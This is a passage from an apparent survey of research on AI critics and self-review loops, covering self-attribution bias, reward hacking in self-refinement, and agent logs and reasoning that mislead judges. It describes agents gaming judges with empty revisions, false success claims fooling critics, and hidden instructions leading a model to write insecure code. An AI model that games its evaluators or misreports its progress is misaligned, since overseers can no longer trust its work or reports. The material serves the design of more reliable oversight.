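The claim also failed when Song restored the excluded run and corrected for nine comparisons, because the second self-review was still the only condition that differed significantly from Cross-Context Review. The remaining same-model records also lack raw model output, and Song describes them as unverified.

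The language of the reviews also changed with context, which complicates the comparison. According to the second version of the paper, critics in the original session continued in Korean, while critics in new sessions switched to English. But according to the later re-analysis, 20 of the 30 Cross-Context reviews in run 1 were in English, and the reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean.

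Using English could have helped or hurt the new session. The model may reason better in English, but the program that matched findings to errors looked partly for words from the Korean descriptions of those errors. A finding needed two points to count. It earned three for naming the exact line, one for a nearby line, one for the right type of error and up to four for shared keywords. An English finding with the exact line number would have counted even without shared keywords, but one with a vague location might not have.

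### Why the second self-review scored lower

The gap between Cross-Context Review and the second self-review may have causes other than the production history, such as the wording of the request. The prompt for the second self-review asked the model to check again, "focusing especially on parts you did not point out before". A critic that follows this instruction will leave out errors it has already reported, so its second review will match fewer of the planted errors and could score lower even if the history did not bias it.

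A second review can also lower the score when it happens in a new session. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) used the same artifacts and model but with all the prompts in Korean, and about 95% of the output was in Korean. A single review in a new session scored an F1 of 37.6%, which is higher than in the first experiment because the matching program now handled Korean word endings better. When another new session reviewed the artifact from scratch and Song pooled the two sets of findings, F1 fell to 26.3%. Recall rose from 52.9% to 62.0%, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 9.7 per artifact.

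Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which lowered precision whenever both reviews reported the same error. Without the penalty for duplicates, the average counts give an F1 of about 41% for one review and 35% for two, so the gap shrinks from 11 points to 6. Song suggests that critics invent faults in later rounds because they are under pressure to find something new. That pressure cannot explain the result for two independent reviews, because the second critic had no information about the first review. A simpler explanation is that every review contains false alarms, and two reviews contain more than one does.

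In another condition of the same experiment, additional text distracted some critics. After the first review, the critic wrote questions about the artifact, and a separate session answered them. The next critic saw the artifact along with the questions and answers. In early tests, some critics began to review the answers. In one case, three of the four new findings were about mistakes in the answers, not the artifact. Song then told the critics to use the answers only for reference, but false alarms fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact. Still, second reviews with the questions and answers scored better than those without them (30.3% against 26.3%), so the additional text was not harmful overall.

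*More Rounds, More Noise* concludes that separating the contexts is "necessary and sufficient" for better review. But this conclusion relies on the first version's comparison with self-review, which Song has since withdrawn.

### Whether the request made a difference

Cross-Context Review and self-review also differ in whether the critic can see the user's request. Subagent review helps separate the effect of the request from that of a new session, because it uses a new session but includes the request. It scored about 3 points lower than self-review, which suggests that a new session alone is not enough to improve the review, although Song did not test this difference.

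Including the request may have made the reviews slightly worse. Song also tested three models from other developers with and without the request. Withholding it changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These differences are small, and Song did not test them for significance. The planted errors also favor a critic that sees only the artifact, because most were put into finished work and should be visible there, unlike an error that arises because the generator misunderstood the user.

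Song's results show no sign that the production history hid a particular set of errors from the critic. If it had, reviews in the old and new sessions should have found different errors. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found, divided by the number at least one found. The overlap averaged 52% for two Cross-Context reviews, 62% for two self-reviews and 60% for one of each, so reviews from different conditions overlapped about as much as reviews from the same condition.

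### Rating the model's own earlier turn

A conversation with a language model is a series of messages, or turns, that alternate between the user and the model. In the original session, the artifact is in one of the model's turns, but in a new session it is usually in a user turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested in *Self-Attribution Bias* whether this difference affects how a model judges the work.

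Ten models rated the same action in different positions in a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's turn in a new context. In the "previous turn" condition, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single answer. The actions included fixes for real programming problems, code with security holes, and emails that leaked confidential documents.

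For the programming problems, Khullar and colleagues used automatic tests to find out which patches worked. They then used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. A critic that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always rates working patches higher has an AUROC of 1.

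| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New context, in the user's turn | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn | 0.89 |

The critic put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in the new context, compared with 8 to 11 in 100 in the original conversation. The bias mostly raised the ratings of patches that failed the tests, while the ratings of good patches changed less. This is especially harmful in a critic because it makes bad work harder to tell from good work. The paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the model that gave these ratings, but a figure caption names GPT-5.

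The effect was sometimes much larger in the safety tests. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch with a security hole. The researchers had hidden instructions in the code that led the model to write the hole. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Some ratings moved in the other direction, but large shifts that way were five to ten times less common.

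Telling a model who had written the work made little difference. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in the user's turn and either told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. Average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a 10-point scale. Hiding the author's name from a critic will therefore do little to remove this bias.

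On the programming problems, the position of the work was not enough to cause the bias either, since AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the model's earlier turn contained another model's patch. The bias was strongest when the patch was in the model's own turn and the model had written it. The wording of the prompt and the length of the conversation are unlikely explanations, because both would affect another model's patch too. The results were less clear for other tasks. In the computer-use scenarios, models rated actions in their own turn as less risky even though they had not produced them.

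Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias.

These results favor reviewing in a new context, though the critic can still be the same model. A developer could overlook the problem by testing the critic only on a fixed set of patches from other sources, where its AUROC would be 0.99, compared with 0.89 to 0.92 on its own work. But the experiments used short tasks with simple prompts and did not include long working sessions.

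### Correcting an error without being asked

A model may also fail to correct its own error because it never starts looking for one. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same wrong answer in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the wrong answer is that 1 + 1 equals 3. The model corrects this error when it is in the user's message, but ends its turn without correcting it when it is in the model's own reply.

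Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot. If A_own is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own turn, and A_user is the share after the same error in the user's turn, then

```
blind spot = 1 − A_own / A_user
```

The value is 0 if the model does equally well in both positions, and 1 if it sometimes recovers from errors in the user's turn but never from those in its own. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 0.645. On grade-school math, these models recovered from 88% of errors in the user's turn and 18% in their own.

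Claude Sonnet 4 did better but also had a blind spot. It recovered from 97.4% of grade-school math errors in the user's turn and 65.5% in its own, a blind spot of 33%. On trivial questions like 1 + 1, the blind spot was 57%, so problem difficulty does not explain it.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples written by people, which rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that did include corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training.

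Tsui also changed the model's internal activity directly, using the average difference between its internal state after an error in its own turn and after the same error in the user's turn. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B toward the "user" state raised its recovery rate on grade-school math from 1.9% to as much as 31%, while a random shift of moderate strength had almost no effect. The rate was 65% when the error was actually in the user's turn, so the shift closed only part of the gap. Still, the result shows that the model's representation of whose turn it is can affect whether it corrects an error.

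The 64.5% figure does not measure how much a critic gains from a new session, because nobody asked these models to review anything. A request to find faults may, like the word "Wait", start a check that would not otherwise happen. Every example also contained an error, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would reject correct work. That rate matters because an overly harsh critic leads the generator to damage the work when it revises.

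The models had also not made most of these errors themselves. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in the user's turn. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. If 40 of 100 answers were wrong, that would repair about two to four, and any second attempt might have repaired some of those. In most cases the model may not have known the right answer, and a new session cannot supply it.

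Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn. This seems to conflict with the finding by Khullar and colleagues that reasoning did not remove self-attribution bias. But Tsui measured whether a model recovers from an error while it is still solving the problem, and Khullar and colleagues measured how it rates finished work. A model may have learned to reconsider in the middle of a solution but still rate the final result too generously. Since most leading models now reason before they answer, the ratings from Khullar and colleagues are probably the better guide to how these models would behave as critics.

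*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026) tests assistants that call software tools, using 12 models and 968 dialogues with planted errors. The models reliably found users' errors but struggled with assistants' errors. Their performance also dropped sharply when they had to find and repair their own earlier mistakes instead of criticizing someone else's dialogue. The comparison between user and assistant errors is less controlled than Tsui's, which kept the error the same, because users and assistants make different kinds of mistakes.

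### Sharing the history over several rounds

The experiments so far concern a single judgment, while *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied how a critic's scores change when the loop repeats. The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, scored each essay from 1 to 10 and gave feedback as judge, then revised the essay as author.

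Pan and colleagues let the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds, which gives four combinations. Three people scored each version of every essay using the judge's criteria. Nobody scored more than one version from the same series, so the graders could not tell how an essay had developed.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human graders' scores. By the last round the human scores were falling, while the judge's remained high. This is reward hacking, because the judge's score rose while the quality it was supposed to measure did not. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the human graders.

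Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier conversation, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. The essay, the model and the criteria were the same, so the conversation must have contributed to the inflated scores. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploit the same misunderstandings because they run on the same model, but this cannot fully explain the inflation, since the judge without the history ran on that model too. Having just asked for improvements may also make a judge more likely to score the next version as improved.

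The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores did not depend only on the amount of history. The scores clearly diverged when both roles saw one earlier round, and diverged further when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even when the judge was the one that saw three.

The result suggests that giving the generator and critic different contexts may help, even if neither context is clean. But with only 23 essays, a gap that is not statistically significant could still be real, and it is unclear why a difference of two rounds should matter so much.

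The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Its scores were still higher than the human scores, but the two did not move in opposite directions, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Stronger models may therefore be less susceptible, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

Evidence from newer models is indirect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that revise themselves to earn higher scores from a judge. One revision was valid in form but empty in content, and the score still went up. The paper compares this to the results of Pan and colleagues but does not repeat their experiment, so it cannot show whether shared history still makes the problem worse.

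### Separating the possible causes

Starting a new session removes the production history, moves the artifact into the user's turn, and shortens the context. The experiments differ in how far they separate the effects of these three changes.

| Experiment | What changed | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Song | The history, the turn, the length of the context, and sometimes the request and the language | None of the three |
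| Khullar and colleagues | The turn, and whether the model had written the work | The effect of finding its own work in its own turn |
| Tsui | Only the turn | The turn, when nobody has asked for a review |
| Pan and colleagues | How many earlier rounds the author and judge saw | The effect of shared history, partly separated from length |

The evidence is strongest for an effect of the turn in which the work appears. Tsui kept the error and the surrounding text the same, and Khullar and colleagues found that the effect on code ratings mostly disappeared when another model had written the patch. A designer could get this benefit without hiding anything from the critic by copying the artifact and its history into a user message, but none of these experiments tested this with a long history.

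The evidence on removing the earlier conversation is weaker. The most direct comparison tested GPT-3.5 with and without it, but the model is old and the conversation contained only essays and feedback. It did not include an agent's trace, which other experiments have found can help a critic.

These experiments barely test the effect of context length, although it is the main reason Cognition gives for reviewing in a new session. In the essay experiment, a judge that saw three earlier rounds did no worse than a judge that saw one, when the author saw a different number of rounds than the judge. But a few essays are far shorter than the history of a long debugging session, and none of the experiments isolated the effect of length by replacing the real history with irrelevant text of the same length.

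## Experiments that show the critic the generator's logs and claims

In the experiments so far, the production history was usually little more than a few earlier messages. The trace of an agent that works for hours mixes records of what happened with the agent's own account of its work, including its plans, reasoning and reports of success. Experiments from 2026 suggest that critics need the records to find some faults, and that the agent's account can make them miss others.

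### A log that outweighs the video

In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) tested critics of AI-generated video. Each clip came from a prompt for two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. Xu labelled all 109 clips by hand. The second event happened in 50 of them and visibly did not in the other 59, where the woman might pick up the mug and just hold it.

The critic saw 16 frames and had to decide whether the second event took place. Xu changed only the accompanying text, which was a narration, a subtitle inside the frames or a log of the generator's work. The table gives the share of failed clips that each critic accepted.

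| Critic | No text | Log reporting success | Same log, with an instruction to ignore text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The three open-weight Qwen models accepted most of the failures once they had the log. A log that described a different event had the opposite effect. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 82% of the good clips when it was given no text and none when it was given that log. The same model largely ignored narration and subtitles that wrongly supported the event, so it seems to have learned to discount captions but not tool logs.

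The log in this test included both a successful call to the video generator and a check that had supposedly found all the events present, which was false for the failed clips. Trusting a check is reasonable if the checker has looked at the clip, so the figures of 78% to 90% partly measure trust in a false check result. In a later test with 36 failed clips, the log contained only the plan and a successful generation. Qwen3-VL-8B still accepted 72% of the failures, but the 32B model accepted only 25%.

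Text has the most influence when the frames leave the critic unsure. Suppose a log multiplies the odds of acceptance by 20. A 20% chance of accepting a clip then becomes 83%, but a 0.1% chance becomes only 2%. Xu found this pattern in real videos. When they clearly showed the wrong action, a supporting log raised false acceptance by only 5 to 20 points. Generators often fail by doing most, but not all, of what the user asked, so a critic in a loop will see many uncertain cases.

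The closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic barely reacted to the log, although without text they were no more accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B. Xu infers that the difference comes from what each model learned to rely on in training. The evidence for the strongest models is thin, since Claude Opus 5 was tested on only ten failed clips. Closed models were also swayed in some cases. A false subtitle raised GPT-5.4-mini's false acceptances from 12% to 27%. In a test with 17 pairs of shots of the same person, Claude Opus 5 accepted all 17 without a log, but only 13 with a log that wrongly described the second shot as using a new character.

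### The same critic in a repair loop

Xu then simulated a loop that started with 36 failed clips and ran for up to four rounds. In each round, the critic saw the frames and the log. If it rejected the clip, a planning model could generate a new one, which had an 85% chance of being right. The planning model could also add narration or ask for another check, which were much cheaper and left the video unchanged.

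With Qwen3-VL-8B as the critic, all 36 clips eventually passed, but only ten (28%) showed the event. The critic accepted the other 26 before the planner could act. The planner did not try to deceive the critic. It chose to generate a new clip in all 13 of its decisions, and the starting log contained only true statements.

This puts a ceiling on what any planner can achieve. Let α be the share of failures that the critic accepts at first sight. Out of N failures, αN leave the loop immediately and stay wrong, so repair can reach only the remaining (1 − α)N:

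```
true pass rate ≤ 1 − α
```

| Critic | What it saw | Failures accepted before repair | Ceiling | Best true pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames and log | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames only | 14% | 86% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames and log | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames only | 8% | 92% | 92% |

Xu points out that the close match is mostly arithmetic. A real loop may end below the ceiling, because the critic can also accept a newly generated clip that is a failure.

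Ordinary loops start with some correct work, so a designer should expect a higher figure than the 28%. If a share A of the work is right at the start and the loop does not damage it, the ceiling becomes 1 − α(1 − A), where α is the share of wrong work that the critic accepts. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 answers were right and the critic accepted 25% of the wrong ones, which gives a ceiling of 90%. The constant-rate theory of repeated rounds is more optimistic because it assumes that every answer goes through every round, so a later round can repair an error that an earlier one missed. A loop that stops at the first approval cannot repair an error once the critic has accepted it.

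The log misled the 8B critic and also made its loop look efficient. The loop used 0.36 video generations per clip with the log, against 1.11 when the critic saw only the frames, because most of the failed clips never went back for repair.

### A weak checker's verdict in the log

Some systems run a lightweight checker during the work and a stronger critic at the end. To imitate this, Xu wrote the 8B model's verdict on each clip into the log that the 32B model read. The 32B model's false acceptances rose from 25% to 69%, and the loop's true pass rate fell from 75% to 31%.

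Xu describes how errors pass from one checker to the next with a simple formula. Let a be the stronger critic's own rate of false acceptance, u the weaker checker's rate, and p the chance that the stronger critic adopts a wrong approval it would not have given itself:

```
false acceptance = a + p × (1 − a) × u
```

With u = 0.72 and a = 0.08, the 32B model's acceptance rate when it saw only frames, the observed 69% implies that p is 0.92. Setting a to 0.25, the model's acceptance rate with the ordinary log, gives a p of about 0.81. On either estimate, the stronger model usually deferred to the weaker one, so its approval added little to the approval already in the log. A designer who wants two opinions should therefore hide the earlier verdict from the later critic, at least until that critic has reached its own.

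### Written reasoning and descriptions

An agent's reasoning can mislead a critic in a similar way. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took 800 recorded attempts at web tasks, such as booking a hotel, and changed only the agent's written reasoning, leaving its actions and the screenshots the same. In one case, the agent selected March 31 instead of March 30, and the critic correctly failed the attempt. The critic passed the same attempt when the rewritten reasoning included a false claim that the agent had chosen the correct date, even though the wrong click was still in the record.

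False reports of progress raised false acceptance by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and the open model GLM-4.1V. Changes in tone alone typically added 5 to 10 points. Some models were more resistant. A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Letting the critic reason for longer or taking a majority vote over several verdicts also reduced the effect but did not remove it.

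Removing the reasoning solves this problem, but critics then recognized fewer of the real successes, by up to 13 points for o4-mini, probably because they could not tell why the agent had taken some of its actions. *Gaming the Judge* suggests that such remedies mostly make critics stricter, without making them better at telling success from failure. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) suggests that mistakes in the reasoning may also help a critic spot a wrong answer, though fluent but false reasoning may mislead it.

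AI code reviewers have a similar weakness. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that the description attached to a code change could lead them to miss known security holes.

### Faults that only the trace shows

Some faults appear only in the trace, so a critic that can't see it will miss them. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where an agent must check that a customer is eligible before it issues a refund. If the agent skips the check and refunds the correct amount, its final reply is the same as if it had followed the rules.

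Mohammadi added 300 single faults to copies of correct runs, and 200 of them left the reply unchanged. A critic running on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, shown only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of those 200 faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so this recall did not reflect any ability to detect the faults.

The same model caught all 200 hidden faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It was much worse at checking the reply itself. Of four false promises that Mohammadi added to replies, it flagged one every time, but it flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases. The model also did worse at separating hidden faults from correct runs when it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply. The gap between its flag rates for the two fell from 100 percentage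 points to 69.

Critics also do worse when they see only part of the evidence. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026), the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments on one set of agent runs was 24.3% when a quarter of the relevant evidence was hidden and 31.4% when three quarters was hidden.

The same applies to the material the work is supposed to follow. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that they did not give the cost. A critic that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

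On a larger set of factual claims, Kumar and colleagues scored each critic by averaging the share of errors it flagged and the share of correct claims it left alone. Guessing would score 50%. Three critics scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using a better model did not make up for the missing source.

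Kumar and colleagues also found, as *Seq@K* did, that an uninformed critic can be worse than no critic. In an instruction-following test, a generator initially satisfied 84% of the constraints. That fell to 70% after it revised with feedback from a critic that saw neither the user's request nor the constraints, but rose to 87% when it was simply told to revise. A critic that saw the request but not the constraints did nearly as much harm.

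These results do not imply that more text is always better. A critic given only the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of the recall it had with the whole source. Replacing the source with a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the numerical targets, so their measurements are better evidence than the theory behind them.

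### Checking each claim at its source

A critic can use the trace without trusting the generator's account if it looks up each claim. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a critic called Sauron that works in three steps:

1. An investigator searches the trace and the final state, meaning the files and data that exist when the agent finishes. It proposes factual claims, each with a pointer to its source.
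2. A verifier opens the source. Software compares exact values, while a separate model call judges claims that need interpretation. That call sees only the claim and the cited passage.
3. A final check accepts the investigator's verdict only if verified claims support it.

In one task, an agent had to update a budget report and said it had. The saved report listed $1,147 of Amazon purchases, but the account data in the trace showed $1,832.48. Sauron could find the error only by comparing the report with the trace. The second step uses a clean context on a very small scale.

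Sanayei and colleagues first compared Sauron with other critics on 2,586 requirements from 100 personal-assistant tasks, using human judgments as the standard. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron had an F1 of 0.96. Gandalf, which inspects the final state but not the trace, scored 0.92 and cost more to run. Autorubric, which reads only the agent's reply, scored 0.65. The gap between Sauron and Gandalf was wider on requirements about how the agent had worked, where Sauron scored 0.97 and Gandalf 0.90.

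The differences were much larger in a second test of 637 pairs of runs, in which only one run per pair contained a planted fault.

| Critic | Evidence | Faults detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Searches the trace and final state | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf | Final state and full trace | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric | Reply | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric | Reply and full trace | 84% | 13% |

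The full trace made both of the other critics much more accurate, but they still missed many faults. They did especially badly when the agent's claims conflicted with the final state. In these cases, both critics flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones with the full trace, even though Gandalf could inspect the state.

Sanayei and colleagues also tested variants of Sauron. Removing the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, while switching off claim verification lowered it by only 0.03. Putting the whole trace into the investigator's context raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost. Access to the trace therefore mattered more than the separate check on each claim, and a long trace did not confuse this critic. Much of Sauron's lead over the other critics must come from something else, possibly its instructions, which forbid it to approve a requirement just because the agent reports success. The other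 critics kept their standard instructions, which their designers had not written for reading traces.

The planted faults may also have suited Sauron, since the same team wrote both. But Sauron also led on a separate benchmark of real agent errors. On the larger part of that benchmark, it located 73% of the errors, against 55% for the next best critic, at about twice the cost. Sanayei and colleagues have not tested Sauron against a generator trained to exploit it.

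### Claims and records

Xu's critics did worse when they were shown a log, while Sanayei and colleagues' critics did better. These results are compatible, because whether a line in a log is useful evidence can depend on the question.

| Entry in the trace | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for a shot in which a woman drinks from a mug | What the generator intended | Whether she drinks |
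| "Status: success" from the video generator | That the call finished | What the video shows |
| A checker's "pass" | That a checker approved the clip | Whether the checker was right |
| Data that an account lookup returned | What the agent received | Whether it reported the data correctly |
| "Done, report updated" | That the agent claimed to have finished | Whether the report is correct |

A record is useful to a critic if the generator could not have changed it by describing the work differently. For example, the system that runs the tools normally logs an account lookup, so the entry stays the same whatever the generator says about it. A plan or a claim of success depends entirely on the generator. The generator can also write a false statement into a file that becomes part of the final state, so where a record is stored doesn't reliably show whether the critic can trust it. Sanayei and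 colleagues warn that such statements could still mislead their critic.

*EIO-Agents* (2026) formalizes the distinction in rules called evidence contracts, which state what a critic must cite for each requirement and what it may not use as proof. For example, to show that an agent obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a document, the critic must cite both the document and something the agent did. The document provides context but doesn't prove what the agent did. Only 11 of the system's 110 combinations of evidence and source count as direct proof of an agent's actions.

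Critics can also create their own records. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) converts claims about finished work into checks and runs them. On 445 runs of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, it judged success more accurately than the best critic that only assigned scores. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded a program that violated the task's written conditions, and the verifier produced an input that demonstrated the failure. A developer can check such a failure by running the program on the input, without trusting the generator or the critic.

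### Giving each requirement the evidence that can settle it

Xu's remedy is least-privilege judging. Whoever writes a requirement also states what type of evidence can settle it, and the system sends the critic only that evidence. A critic checking "The woman drinks from the mug" sees only frames, while one checking "the agent wrote a plan before generating the video" sees only the trace. For visual requirements, software also blurs any text inside the frames.

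This raised the true pass rate in the repair loop from 28% to 86% for the 8B critic and from 75% to 92% for the 32B critic. Blurring subtitles that falsely supported the event reduced the 8B critic's false acceptances from 50% to 14%, the same rate as without subtitles. For three of the four requirements about the process, the trace alone gave the same accuracy as the trace and frames together. For the fourth, the trace alone gave slightly lower accuracy (89% against 93%).

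This method leaves the log out, so it does not depend on the critic following an instruction to ignore it. It is useful even for a model that seems unaffected by logs, because the next version may respond to them differently. It cannot correct a critic that misreads the frames, and Xu tested it only in a simulation with one family of open models.

Least-privilege judging also depends on choosing the right evidence. Many requirements concern agreement between two sources, such as whether the total in a report matches the account data. A critic that saw only the report would miss the error, so the rule has to allow more than one type of evidence. It must also allow the source texts and instructions that Kumar and colleagues found essential. If the rule were applied too narrowly, critics would be as uninformed as those that made the work worse in their experiments.

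The order in which a system reads the evidence may also matter. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) checks reasoning step by step against a list of facts and constraints. One model call extracts the list from the task before the checker sees the generator's reasoning, so it cannot omit a constraint because the reasoning violates it. Compared with doing everything in a single call, this raised success on 150 planning tasks from 88.4% to 94.7%. On 30 competition math problems, it gained only one more correct answer, and on 150 questions about family relationships, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.7% to 69.3%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extracting constraints helps less when a task states few of them explicitly.

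### Showing the critic related cases

A critic may also benefit from seeing other work by the same generator. Garg, Cheezum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JAF* (Judge Agent Forest) on 315 cloud assets, such as virtual machines, that had potentially unsafe settings. The generator had to decide which software needed those settings. One critic reviewed each answer in isolation. The other also saw the generator's answers for eight other assets, four of which involved some of the same software.

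After five rounds, answers from the loop with related cases were more likely to pass a final evaluation than answers from the loop with the isolated critic, even when the isolated critic had ten rounds. Related cases can reveal inconsistencies that are invisible in a single answer. If the generator concludes that a backup program needs full access on one machine but not on a nearly identical one, at least one of the answers is probably wrong.

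The design of the evaluation favored this method, however. The same model acted as generator, critic and final evaluator, and the evaluator also saw related cases when it graded the answers. It may have rewarded answers for agreeing with one another, which the critic with related cases had encouraged. Garg and colleagues did not compare the grades with human labels for these assets. If the generator had made the same mistake on every machine, the related cases would have made that mistake look more credible.

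## Experiments on whether revising after critique improves the result

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether language models can improve their own work by criticizing it. Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine raised scores on seven tasks by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely. When GPT-4 had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given words, its score rose from 15 to 45. In dialogue, its refined replies beat its original ones in about three quarters of comparisons. On grade-school math, its accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

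When ChatGPT critiqued its own math solutions, it found nothing wrong with 94% of them, although only about 75% were right. It could therefore have flagged at most 6 of the roughly 25 wrong solutions in every 100, a recall of no more than about 24%.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could correct their own answers to reasoning questions without outside information. In each round, the model reviewed its answer, wrote feedback and answered again.

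| Model and test | First answer | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 2, grade-school math | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Accuracy was lower after two rounds than at the start in every case. GPT-3.5 lost half its right answers on the multiple-choice commonsense test. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, so a request to find problems can push the model toward one of them.

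### Why the early results conflicted

The results conflict partly because the experiments used different tasks. It is easy to check whether a text contains 30 given words, but a wrong step in a calculation can look reasonable. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research up to May 2024 and found that revision without outside help worked mainly where checking an answer was much easier than producing one. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

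Some gains also came from weak first prompts. In the word-list task, Self-Refine's original instruction did not make clear that the text had to contain every word, but the critique step checked for missing words. With that prompt, ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67% after revision. Huang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the first prompt, and coverage reached 81.8% without critique. Applying Self-Refine to these better texts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

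Kamoi and colleagues found the same problem in other work, including Constitutional AI, where the first prompt did not ask for a harmless answer. That setup was reasonable for producing training examples, but it cannot show that critique works better than a clearer instruction.

Two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, stopped revising an answer once it matched the answer key, so they could not change a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% in math and from 75.8% to 89.7% on the commonsense questions.

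Guessing could account for much of the commonsense gain. Each question has five options, so someone who knew which answers were wrong could guess among the other four. Two guesses per wrong answer, without repeating an option, would correct half of them on average and raise accuracy to about 88%.

On the math problems, revising with the answer key raised accuracy by 8.4 points, all from correcting wrong answers. Revising without the key lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. If the model corrected equally many wrong answers in both cases, then without the key it must have changed nearly 10% of all answers from right to wrong.

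Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no earlier study had shown reliable gains on general tasks from prompting a model to criticize itself. Revision did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training. They also recommended giving the generator the best possible first prompt before measuring what critique adds. This is the right way to judge critique, although a user who only wants a better result may not care which step produced it.

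### Finding errors and fixing them

A loop can fail because the critic misses the fault or because the generator cannot fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested error finding and error fixing separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words, with a label for the first wrong step in each. In one solution, the model was sorting four words and dropped "hypochlorite" from the list at the fourth step.

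GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the first mistake, or recognizing that there was none, but it was right only 52.9% of the time. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could correct a solution when told where the first mistake was. The model rewrote that step and continued from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of the right answers wrong. (A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.) Rewriting a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right answers wrong.

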